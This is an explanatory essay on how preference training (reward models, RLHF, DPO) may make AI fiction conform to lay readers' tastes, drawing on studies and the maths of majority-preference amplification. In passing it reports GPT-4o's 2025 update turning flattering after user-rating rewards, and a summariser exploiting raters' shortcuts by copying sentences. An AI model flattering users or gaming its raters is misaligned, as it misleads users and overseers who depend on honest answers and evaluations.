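# Lay reader preference as a training signal for AI creative writing

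## The claim, and how preferences train a model

Large language models are programs that produce text piece by piece, and developers build them in two phases. During pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well how a given text will continue. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Much of post-training relies on people who read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They include paid contractors and ordinary chatbot users, and some of the requests are for stories and poems.

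Lay readers' preferences may have shaped the fiction that AI systems write. The suspicion arises from a difference between lay and expert readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a study in which 28 readers from leading American creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers recruited online compared pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI system. When the systems worked from a prompt alone, the writing-programme readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the others leaned towards the AI excerpts for quality of writing. A New York Times quiz found a similar lean among a larger group of readers, under less controlled conditions. According to the forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own versions of passages by famous authors,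 and readers chose between the original and the AI version in five pairs. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text.

A lay reader is a person without professional or academic training in literature or creative writing. An expert reader has such training, for example a graduate degree in creative writing. Someone who reads three novels a week may still be a lay reader, because the terms refer only to training. The experts Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. They were therefore comparing their own group's writing with writing from outside it, which may have slightly favored the human excerpts.

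The organisers of a blind comparison do not tell readers who or what wrote the texts, because a label can sway their judgement. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, gave 556 people passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* alongside versions by GPT-4, with no labels, true labels or false ones, and found a systematic bias towards whatever was labelled as human-written. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested labels on short stories and found no reliable effect: average ratings were 4.72 under a human label, 4.52 under an AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences small enough to be due to chance. The effect of a label seems to vary with the material or the readers, and with a blind test researchers don't have to estimate it.

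One explanation of the puzzle is that a blind choice between two passages is very nearly the procedure that trained the model. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, wrote of the Times quiz that AI writing is "literally optimized to be the writing most people prefer" in such tests. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in the Interconnects essay *Why AI writing is mid* that developers tune their models for an average user, which suppresses quirks. He adds that the people who produce the training data often earn a fixed sum per item, so they have a financial reason not to spend long on a rich or difficult answer. Read is explaining why people choose this prose and Lambert why he finds it mediocre, but both point to the same stage of training.

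### One story prompt, from base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, an OpenAI system whose three-step training method became standard. An illustrative customer request in the paper is for a short story about a bear who visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. Open-ended writing like this made up 45.6% of the customer prompts in the paper's data, by far the largest category.

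A base model might not answer this request with a story. On the web, such a line could easily appear in a list of classroom exercises, where the likely continuation is another exercise. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, gives a real example of this behavior. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of web text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

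In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining. For the bear, a contractor would write a story, and training would make the model more likely to produce that story and others like it. A model can therefore pick up a way of telling stories before anyone has compared two of them. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this step. The examples can now come from existing models as well as people, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

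Next the developer has the fine-tuned model write several answers to the same request and shows them to a rater. Suppose two versions of the bear story differ only in their last lines. In ending A, the bear walks home at sunset, knowing that a true friend is never far away. In ending B, the bear finds sand in its fur that night and refuses to wash for some days. The rater picks A. The record of this choice, called a preference pair, contains the request, the two endings and a label showing that the rater chose A, but not the reason. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, so both may be poor. Some interfaces collect finer grades, such as an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

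Developers ask for comparisons because people can tell which of two stories is better far more easily than they can write a good one. Another reason is that raters struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported.

No workforce could read every story that a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single score, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

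P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two endings have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the probability that a rater picks ending A is one half. If A scores one point higher, the exponential is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability rises to 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

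Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. The developer adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). With natural logarithms, this term is 0.31 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point, so the wrongly ranked pair has a larger effect on the parameters. If 73 of every 100 raters choose endings like A over endings like B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about one point.

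The score reflects how often people choose a kind of ending, but not how much they care or why they chose it. Twenty-seven readers who reject ending A because they loathe it affect the score no more than twenty-seven who reject it but are nearly indifferent. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the design of the screen among the influences combined in that one number. He adds that people's preferences change over time and are sometimes circular. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences.

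Once the reward model is ready, the developer can use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the starting model, because the reward model learned from answers like the starting model's and its scores become unreliable for answers that are too different. No person needs to read the new answers, and for InstructGPT this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

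Fiction was among the first things that researchers altered in this way. Ziegler and colleagues gave an early model openings from a collection of books and asked raters to choose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. After the model was tuned on 5,000 of these choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases. In one sample, three characters approach a police station counter where a senior constable is reading papers. The original model continued with plain dialogue. In all three continuations from the tuned model, a policeman smiles, and in one his eyes twinkle. The experiment shows that a few thousand choices are enough to change the tone of a model's stories. It doesn't show what people like when they choose freely, because the raters were told to reward happiness.

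Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. They showed that the RLHF problem, including the penalty, has an exact solution, and that this solution gives an answer's score in terms of how much more probable the trained model makes the answer than the starting model did. The score also includes a term that depends only on the request, but this term cancels when comparing two answers to the same request. Substituting this score for r in the Bradley-Terry formula lets the developer train the model directly on preference pairs. Each step of direct preference optimization, or DPO, raises the probability of ending A relative to ending B, and the step is larger when the model still ranks them in the wrong order.

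Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. A program can confirm the answer to a mathematics problem, run code against tests, or even check that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, but it cannot confirm that the bear's story ends well. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and one of his examples is the question of which poem is better. Developers also apply RLVR to the models that write fiction, so the model that produces the bear story may have had long training on mathematics and code, which could affect its prose.

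In a commercial system, human approval is one reward among several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and says that the relative weights of these rewards shape the result. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The model became so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it, while some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. User ratings probably contributed to the change in the model's manner, but they were only one of several changes made at once, and the problem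 arose in conversation rather than fiction.

### Five links

The explanation that Read and Lambert offer is really a chain of five statements, and it can break at any of them.

1. The judgements come from lay people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. A developer that paid novelists to judge its stories would have a different group.

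2. Lay people favour accessible and familiar writing. They may have no common taste at all: the lay readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed with one another on quality barely more often than chance would produce. A faint common leaning could still survive, since a reward model fits the average of a great many votes.

3. Training amplifies that taste. If 73% of raters prefer ending A and the trained model writes ending A in 73% of its stories, it merely mirrors them. The claim needs a model that leans further than its raters do.

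4. The prose changes accordingly. Raters spend much of their time on summaries, factual questions and advice, and what they reward there might carry over into fiction in some other form, or hardly at all.

5. This is why the models win with lay readers. The first four statements could all be true and the readers could still be choosing on other grounds. Read himself suspects that people who take these quizzes pick the passage they believe to be human, and guess wrong.

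Ziegler and colleagues saw something like the fifth link when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, though it mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and they called it "perilous" to judge a model with the same people whose choices had trained it. Lay readers in a blind test of fiction are different people from the raters, but if the claim is right they share the raters' taste, so a similar caution would apply to their votes.

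### Rival explanations

Causes other than lay reader preference might explain the current style of AI fiction, or its current success. The style could come from imitation data, if the example answers used in SFT, some of them written by earlier models, already had it. It could also come from AI judges, language models that stand in for human raters and may have biases of their own. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Developers also train models to avoid harm and stay neutral on sensitive subjects, which could soften plots and endings regardless of what raters like. Or the models may succeed because they write more skillfully. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), even expert readers came to prefer the AI text after researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's books, a kind of training that doesn't use preference ratings.

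## Whose preferences are used, and what reward models learn from them

Developers take preference data from raters who include paid contractors, visitors to public chat sites, Reddit users, people with training in writing, and language models. These raters work under different instructions, and many of them rarely see a story, whereas the claim begins with lay people choosing between stories.

### Contractors, voters and writers

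The earliest preferences came from paid contractors, who followed rules rather than choosing the passages they liked. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments on continuing text from books, Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to pick the happiest continuation, weighing the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events. Contractors also had to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was cheerful. In a second task, they chose the most vividly descriptive continuation, counting only physical details, such as how a scene looks, sounds or smells. A passage of sharp psychological observation would have lost to one with more physical detail. The choices therefore reflected the contractors' understanding of OpenAI's rules more than anyone's taste. Because votes in the first task combined a safety rule with a judgement of mood, it can be hard to tell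 which of the two explains a choice.

Contractors still produce much of this data. Lambert writes that professional workforces supply it for the most popular models, following long documents that set out priorities and difficult cases. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. Developers have to book people for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Most contractors are probably lay readers, since little of this work requires literary training. But they are paid to read and follow instructions, unlike people who choose a story to enjoy.

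Voters in public chat arenas are closer to lay readers. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government opened in October 2024 and that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voters are unpaid and need no account. The site is popular in schools and universities, and it collects too little information about visitors to distinguish a novelist's vote from a schoolchild's. Few of the votes can be about fiction, because "Arts", the nearest topic in the published breakdown, accounts for 4.7% of topic labels, compared with 17.7% for science and technology and 14.3% for education.

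Arena votes are not always used as training data. compar:IA's terms forbid training on the answers of proprietary models. When its organisers surveyed people who had requested the data, only 25 replied, and about a third of those had used it to train models. Lambert says some applications use their users' choices for training and others use them only to compare models.

The Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts provides votes on fiction alone. Members post short stories in response to suggested premises, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these upvotes into preference pairs. The voters chose to be there and read what they pleased, but their votes may reflect an author's reputation, a joke or the time of posting as well as the story. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein and colleagues (2025) add that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated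 and middle-aged. Some voters probably also write for the forum, so they may have more practice with stories than most lay readers.

A laboratory can also hire people who know about writing. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did this for a test of reward models described in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Two creative writing instructors drafted the outlines of the requests, and 11 annotators with experience evaluating creative work scored the answers. ByteDance used their judgements to test models, not to train them.

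Outsiders mostly can't tell which of these people a leading laboratory relies on. Ordinary users' approval has shaped a commercial model at least once, through the user ratings in the 2025 update to GPT-4o. But Lambert describes the collection of human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, so nobody outside the companies can say what share of the story comparisons behind ChatGPT or Claude came from lay readers. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Many teams avoid the expense of collecting human preferences by using AI feedback instead.

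### The preference pairs behind Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and the intermediate versions of its models. Researchers can therefore compare a model before and after each training stage, and much of the evidence on when in training outputs become alike comes from this family. Models wrote the answers in Olmo 3's preference pairs, and a rule or a GPT model, rather than lay readers, decided which answer was better.

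In delta learning, the developer gives the same request to a larger and a smaller model and records the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without anybody comparing the two. In the most successful dataset in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the dataset held 264,806 pairs. When the researchers read some of the pairs, they found mathematics problems that only the larger model had solved and factual questions that it had answered in more detail. Neither model is strong, and neither needs to be, because the training uses only the difference between the answers. For the bear at the beach, this rule would always mark the larger model's story as better. That may often be right, since larger models tend to write more coherently, but the label doesn't depend on whether a reader enjoyed the story.

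*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, trained on about 200,000 delta learning pairs. The Olmo 3 Instruct model of the same size, which answers directly, trained on about 260,000 pairs, including some that a GPT model had judged. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that delta learning pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different tasks and worked best together. It also reports that the chosen and rejected answers had to differ a good deal. The developers' first attempt, which only used newer models to write the answers, brought no improvement over the data for the previous Olmo.

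If Olmo 3's stories change during preference training, lay readers' votes can't be the direct cause. Lay readers' taste might have influenced them indirectly, because OpenAI trained its GPT models partly on human preferences and a GPT judge may reproduce some of them. But anyone who blames lay readers for Olmo 3's prose would have to show that the judge's choices reflect their taste. A simpler reading is that preference training can change a model's fiction without any lay reader taking part.

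### Preferences made up on the spot

Even when a person does the judging, their choice may not reflect a preference they already had. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seem to have answered without having an opinion. Later work found that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever stands out in the options. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check ratings for both problems before training on them.

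Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from two public datasets in which the same person rated the same item more than once, or rated two very similar items, on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they examined 683 such pairs, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). In 44 of these 136 pairs, the two exchanges were identical. The researchers judged that the rater had no real view in 25 of the 44 and had made one up on the spot in 14. They attributed four to mistakes such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine opinion that was still forming. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. This breakdown covers only inconsistent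 ratings, and in the other 80% of the 683 pairs the scores differed by less than 15 points.

Neither dataset is about fiction. Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes more straightforward than answering a question about values, and that many raters have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Still, raters seem likely to improvise preferences about stories, because they have to choose between endings even though few people have a settled view on, for example, whether a story about a bear's day at the beach should end with friendship or with sand in its fur.

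Undecided raters weaken the reward model's training signal if they choose at random, and can reverse it if many of them use the same shortcut. Suppose that 40% of raters have a preference and split 73 to 27 in favour of ending A, while the other 60% have none. If the undecided raters choose at random, A wins about 59% of the votes. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from one point to just under 0.4. If ending B is longer and every undecided rater picks the longer text, B wins 71% of the votes, and the reward model scores it about 0.9 points higher than A.

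Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency can skew ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. They don't know whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model. For fiction, the likely shortcuts include giving too much weight to an answer's opening, length or formatting, which Lambert lists as common biases in preference data. Apparent lay taste in the data may partly reflect how people choose when they have no strong view.

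### What reward models learn about fiction

Ying and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench to test whether reward models can recognise good writing when there are no errors to detect. It has 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres including fiction, poetry, advertising and functional documents. Twenty models each wrote five answers to every request. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or failure to follow the request.

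The annotators then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3. A well-made but predictable text earned a 2, and a 3 required originality and publishable quality. Four annotators scored the English texts and seven scored the Chinese texts, after a qualifying test and eight hours of training. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

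Ying and colleagues give no coefficient of agreement, so it is hard to say how far the annotators agreed. The two-out-of-three rule is weak, because at least two of three people will always agree even if each picks a winner by tossing a coin. The rule can therefore exclude a pair only when some annotators score the two texts equally. The scores are more reassuring, since the chosen English texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. The texts are only loosely matched for length. Chosen English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

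On average, four standard reward models agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen AI judges without special training averaged 53.9%. Reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test in which one answer is typically unsafe, is wrong or fails to follow the instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors.

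The averages combine models with very different scores. One of the four standard models, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, far above what chance would explain with 1,200 pairs. Another, AceMath, is NVIDIA's reward model for mathematics, so its failure at fiction is unsurprising. The published results also list identical English scores for AceMath and a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of the eight genres, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

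Reward models that write out their reasons before choosing did better, but the headline figure of 81.8% comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two related models that also reason before choosing scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general AI judges either. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better judges.

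The English half of the benchmark reflects the taste of four trained annotators whose scale rewarded originality. If lay readers like competent, predictable stories, a reward model that had learned their taste perfectly could still score poorly. The low scores are therefore evidence that standard reward models don't track the annotators' preference for originality, but they don't show whether the models track what lay readers like.

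LitBench is a better test of that, because its labels are upvotes from Reddit. Fein and colleagues kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and paired those written for the same prompt. The winner had to have clearly more upvotes than the loser and to have been posted later, so that it hadn't won just by being visible for longer. This produced 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge without special training, agreed with the voters on 73% of test pairs, while small open models agreed on 56% to 60%. A standard reward model trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78%. A language model trained to name the winner did equally well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it was trained to reason first. A reward model can evidently learn a good deal about what a particular group of readers likes if it trains on tens of thousands of their choices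 between stories.

The taste the reward model learned only partly matches the sentimental taste that lay readers are claimed to have. Fein and colleagues used a small neural network to find recurring differences between winning and losing stories, and had a language model describe them. Winning stories tended to have warm family relationships, a protagonist who reflects on their feelings, witty or darkly funny dialogue, and jokes about storytelling itself. Losing stories tended to have sustained first-person narration, long explanations of an invented world, vivid pain or illness, and sudden turns from despair to hope. The warmth and the dislike of suffering fit the idea of a sentimental public, but the dark humour and the dislike of sudden hope do not. For example, one prompt was for two sentences that would make the reader cry. The losing story reunites the narrator with a first love, and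 the winning one leaves a grieving man alone in bed. Together, these differences predicted only 61.2% of the votes, so much of what the voters liked remains unexplained.

The learned preferences also transferred poorly to other readers and other texts. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd-workers in the United States and Britain preferred the story ranked best to the one ranked worst 56.4% of the time, a gap of only about a quarter of a point in Bradley-Terry terms. The reward model was also close to chance on four of five sets of pairs from Chakrabarty and colleagues, most of them AI texts with experts' edits or labels. One of the four, on which it scored 54%, came from the public chat site LM Arena. If Reddit users and chat-arena users have different tastes, a model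 trained on one group's votes may not please the other.

### AI judges and predictable stories

AI judges now supply many of the labels, so their own taste could affect the fiction. Training might make a model both write more predictably and favour predictable writing when it judges. Its labels would then push the next model further towards predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this idea in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026). They followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO, and for OLMo-2 through a last stage of RLVR. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, including one about the last phone call ever made.

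To measure predictability, the researchers had another language model read each story one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. They recorded how probable this reader had considered each token that actually came next:

surprise = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the story, and a lower score means a more predictable story. The reader was the base model of the other family, so no model scored its own stories. Zephyr's stories became 25% less surprising after SFT and stayed there after DPO. OLMo-2's became 9% less surprising after SFT, and after DPO they were 7% less surprising than the base model's. Nearly all of the change therefore came from SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, before any preference training.

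Nik Khah and Bahreini got a different result for DPO when they measured how well each family's fully trained model predicted the stories, compared with its base model. On this measure, the stories scored higher after SFT and again after DPO, for all ten prompts in both families. Part of the change is built into the method, because a model predicts its own writing well. But the OLMo-2 stories from the SFT and DPO stages showed the same trend, even though neither of the models used for scoring had written them.

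Next, each version judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed it both stories and read off the probability that it gave to each as the better one, averaging over both orders of display. They then estimated how this probability depended on predictability and length:

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. For OLMo-2, b was −0.057 in the base model and −0.069 after all training. In an average pair, the difference in predictability raised the base model's chance of choosing the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points, and the fully trained model's by about 2.8 points. Zephyr's judges increasingly preferred the less predictable story, with b rising from +0.024 to +0.076. With only ten prompts, the estimates are uncertain, and the data can't rule out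 growth of about 5 points in the pairs that differ most. Even so, the models' writing changed much more clearly than their judging did.

Training also changed how story length and display order affected the judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more creative, both model families leaned further towards longer stories after training. Display order also mattered more, with a swap of the two stories moving the final OLMo-2 judge's answer by 37 points on average, compared with 15 for the base model. When they asked which story was better, training made OLMo-2 lean further towards shorter stories and Zephyr towards longer ones. Some of these shifts may be reactions to endings that broke off, because the researchers had cut stories off at 220 tokens.

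When asked which text was more creative, both base models nearly always chose a story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained versions did so reliably. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Every version passed the same check when asked which text was better, so the word "creative" caused the problem. A developer who used a small model like these to reward creativity could get nearly meaningless labels.

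A cleaner test would use pairs of stories by one writer that differ only in predictability. In the main study, each pair combined stories from two stages of training, so a judge that seems to like unpredictable stories may just like stories from the later stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such single-writer pairs with Zephyr and failed. When they asked it for an improbable story, it wrote melodrama that was no less predictable. They got less predictable stories by making the sampling more random or by selecting the oddest of its ordinary stories, but some of these contradicted themselves. In one, a river that appears on a map has not existed for centuries and has also been erased. Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that made the same choices might be rewarding coherence. Any study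 of typicality bias, a preference for the more familiar of two texts, faces this problem, because the idea applies only when the two are equally good.

These two families show little sign that learning to write predictable fiction makes a model prefer it when judging. However, both families are small and now old, and the GPT models that judged pairs for Olmo 3 may behave differently.

### What a reward model can pass on

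Reward models pose a difficulty for the claim because training can strengthen only what the score reflects. If a reward model gives the same score to a sentimental ending and a strange one, RLHF has no signal favouring either, however strongly readers feel about them. DPO, too, can learn only from regular differences between chosen and rejected answers. For the claim to hold, raters must have a certain taste in fiction, and that taste must appear in the data often and consistently enough for a model to learn it. Fein and colleagues achieved this with a dataset made up entirely of stories. A score learned from a commercial dataset, which mixes stories with other tasks, might reflect little about fiction in particular.

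Length is much easier to learn. In the raw Reddit data, the winning story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without correcting for this, it chose the longer story in most cases. *Olmo 3* describes the same imbalance in pairs that no lay reader had judged. Before filtering, the chosen answer was longer by more than about 500 tokens in a fifth of those pairs. Reward models also learn to detect errors, as their RewardBench results show, and they probably learn to reward fluency, since clumsy sentences are common in rejected answers. Training on such scores would produce fiction that is long, smooth and correct. A lay reader might well prefer it in a blind comparison, even if the reward model had learned nothing specific about lay taste.

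A reward model could still learn to favor sentimentality indirectly. Suppose that contractors chose the more fluent of two stories, and that the fluent stories also tended to end with a lesson about friendship. The reward model could not distinguish whether fluency or the lesson had led to those choices, and it could end up rewarding both.

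## How a slight taste for familiar writing becomes a strong one

RLHF tends to exaggerate the preferences in its data, so a reward model that has learned only a faint preference between two kinds of story can still change a model's fiction a great deal. RLHF can exaggerate any majority preference among raters, and it may also exaggerate one in particular, the widespread preference for text that feels familiar. Both effects follow from the goal that developers set for the model during training.

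### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, the developer adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the request, such as the one for a story about a bear, y is a text that the model writes in answer, and r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives that text. π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that comes out of SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the texts that the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

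At β = 0.1, a story that has become ten times as probable as it was incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. This is small, because under the Bradley-Terry model a story leads its rival by 0.23 points when only 56 raters in 100 prefer it.

The best possible model under this objective has an exact formula, the same one from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

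Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't raise the total, so r − β × log(π* / π₀) must have the same value for every text. Rearranging this gives the formula, in which the trained model's probability for a text is the starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. The formula is much older than language models. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s.

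### What happens to a 60–40 split

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to end the bear story with A or with B, and readers prefer A by 60 to 40, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the gap between the two scores by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. The trained model therefore writes ending A about 58 times for every ending B, or in about 98% of its stories.

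The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would write ending A for other splits and other values of β.

| Readers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result for both RLHF and DPO. It gives the usual range of β in published work as 0.01 to 0.1. The value of 0.1 used here is only illustrative, since a commercial developer may choose another. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β.

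The third link in the claim requires the model to produce the preferred ending more often than raters choose it. Under the formula, this happens whenever β is below 1 and the starting model produces both endings equally often. Undecided raters are also less of an obstacle as a result. Even if their random choices cut ending A's share of the votes from 73% to about 59%, A would still appear in nearly 98% of the stories at β = 0.1.

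Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They point out that with no penalty, a 51 to 49 split makes the model give the majority's answer every time. They also showed that the result depends on the starting model. If the starting model writes ending B nine times out of ten and ending A otherwise, and readers prefer A by 60 to 40, the trained model will write A in 14% of stories at β = 1 and in 86% at β = 0.1. An ending that the starting model never writes stays at zero, however much readers might have liked it, because training on preferences can only change the proportions of what the model could already write.

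Exaggerating the majority's preference isn't always harmful. If 80% of raters choose the version of a story without a continuity error, a model that never makes the error is better than one that makes it in 20% of its stories. Slocum and colleagues similarly argue that overweighting the majority filters out noise. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. But overweighting the majority suppresses minority tastes in the same way that it suppresses mistakes.

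### How far real training goes

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, and real training can fall well short of that. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often trained models gave the chosen answer in a preference pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points below the rate that perfect training would have produced, and DPO rarely reversed the order in which the starting model had ranked two answers. Developers can also choose to stop training early, as Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to do. They say this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the training still has the same target.

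A larger β can also limit the effect, but it can make the model worse at some tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a very small model with automatically checked tasks. At 0.3, the model kept about as much variety on the PantryPlan task as it had started with, and solved 82.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On MathIR, it solved only 20.7% by the same measure at that setting, while a rival method reached 81.6%. A developer who sets one penalty for every kind of request may therefore have to give up some variety in stories to keep the model good at mathematics.

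Slocum and colleagues saw the narrowing in stories. They trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, with DPO on a public preference dataset and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. In both samples they print, the doctor is named Amelia and is caring for her sick father. When they made the sampling more random, one story had a Dr. Amari with a sick sister, but a second broke down into fragments of computer code.

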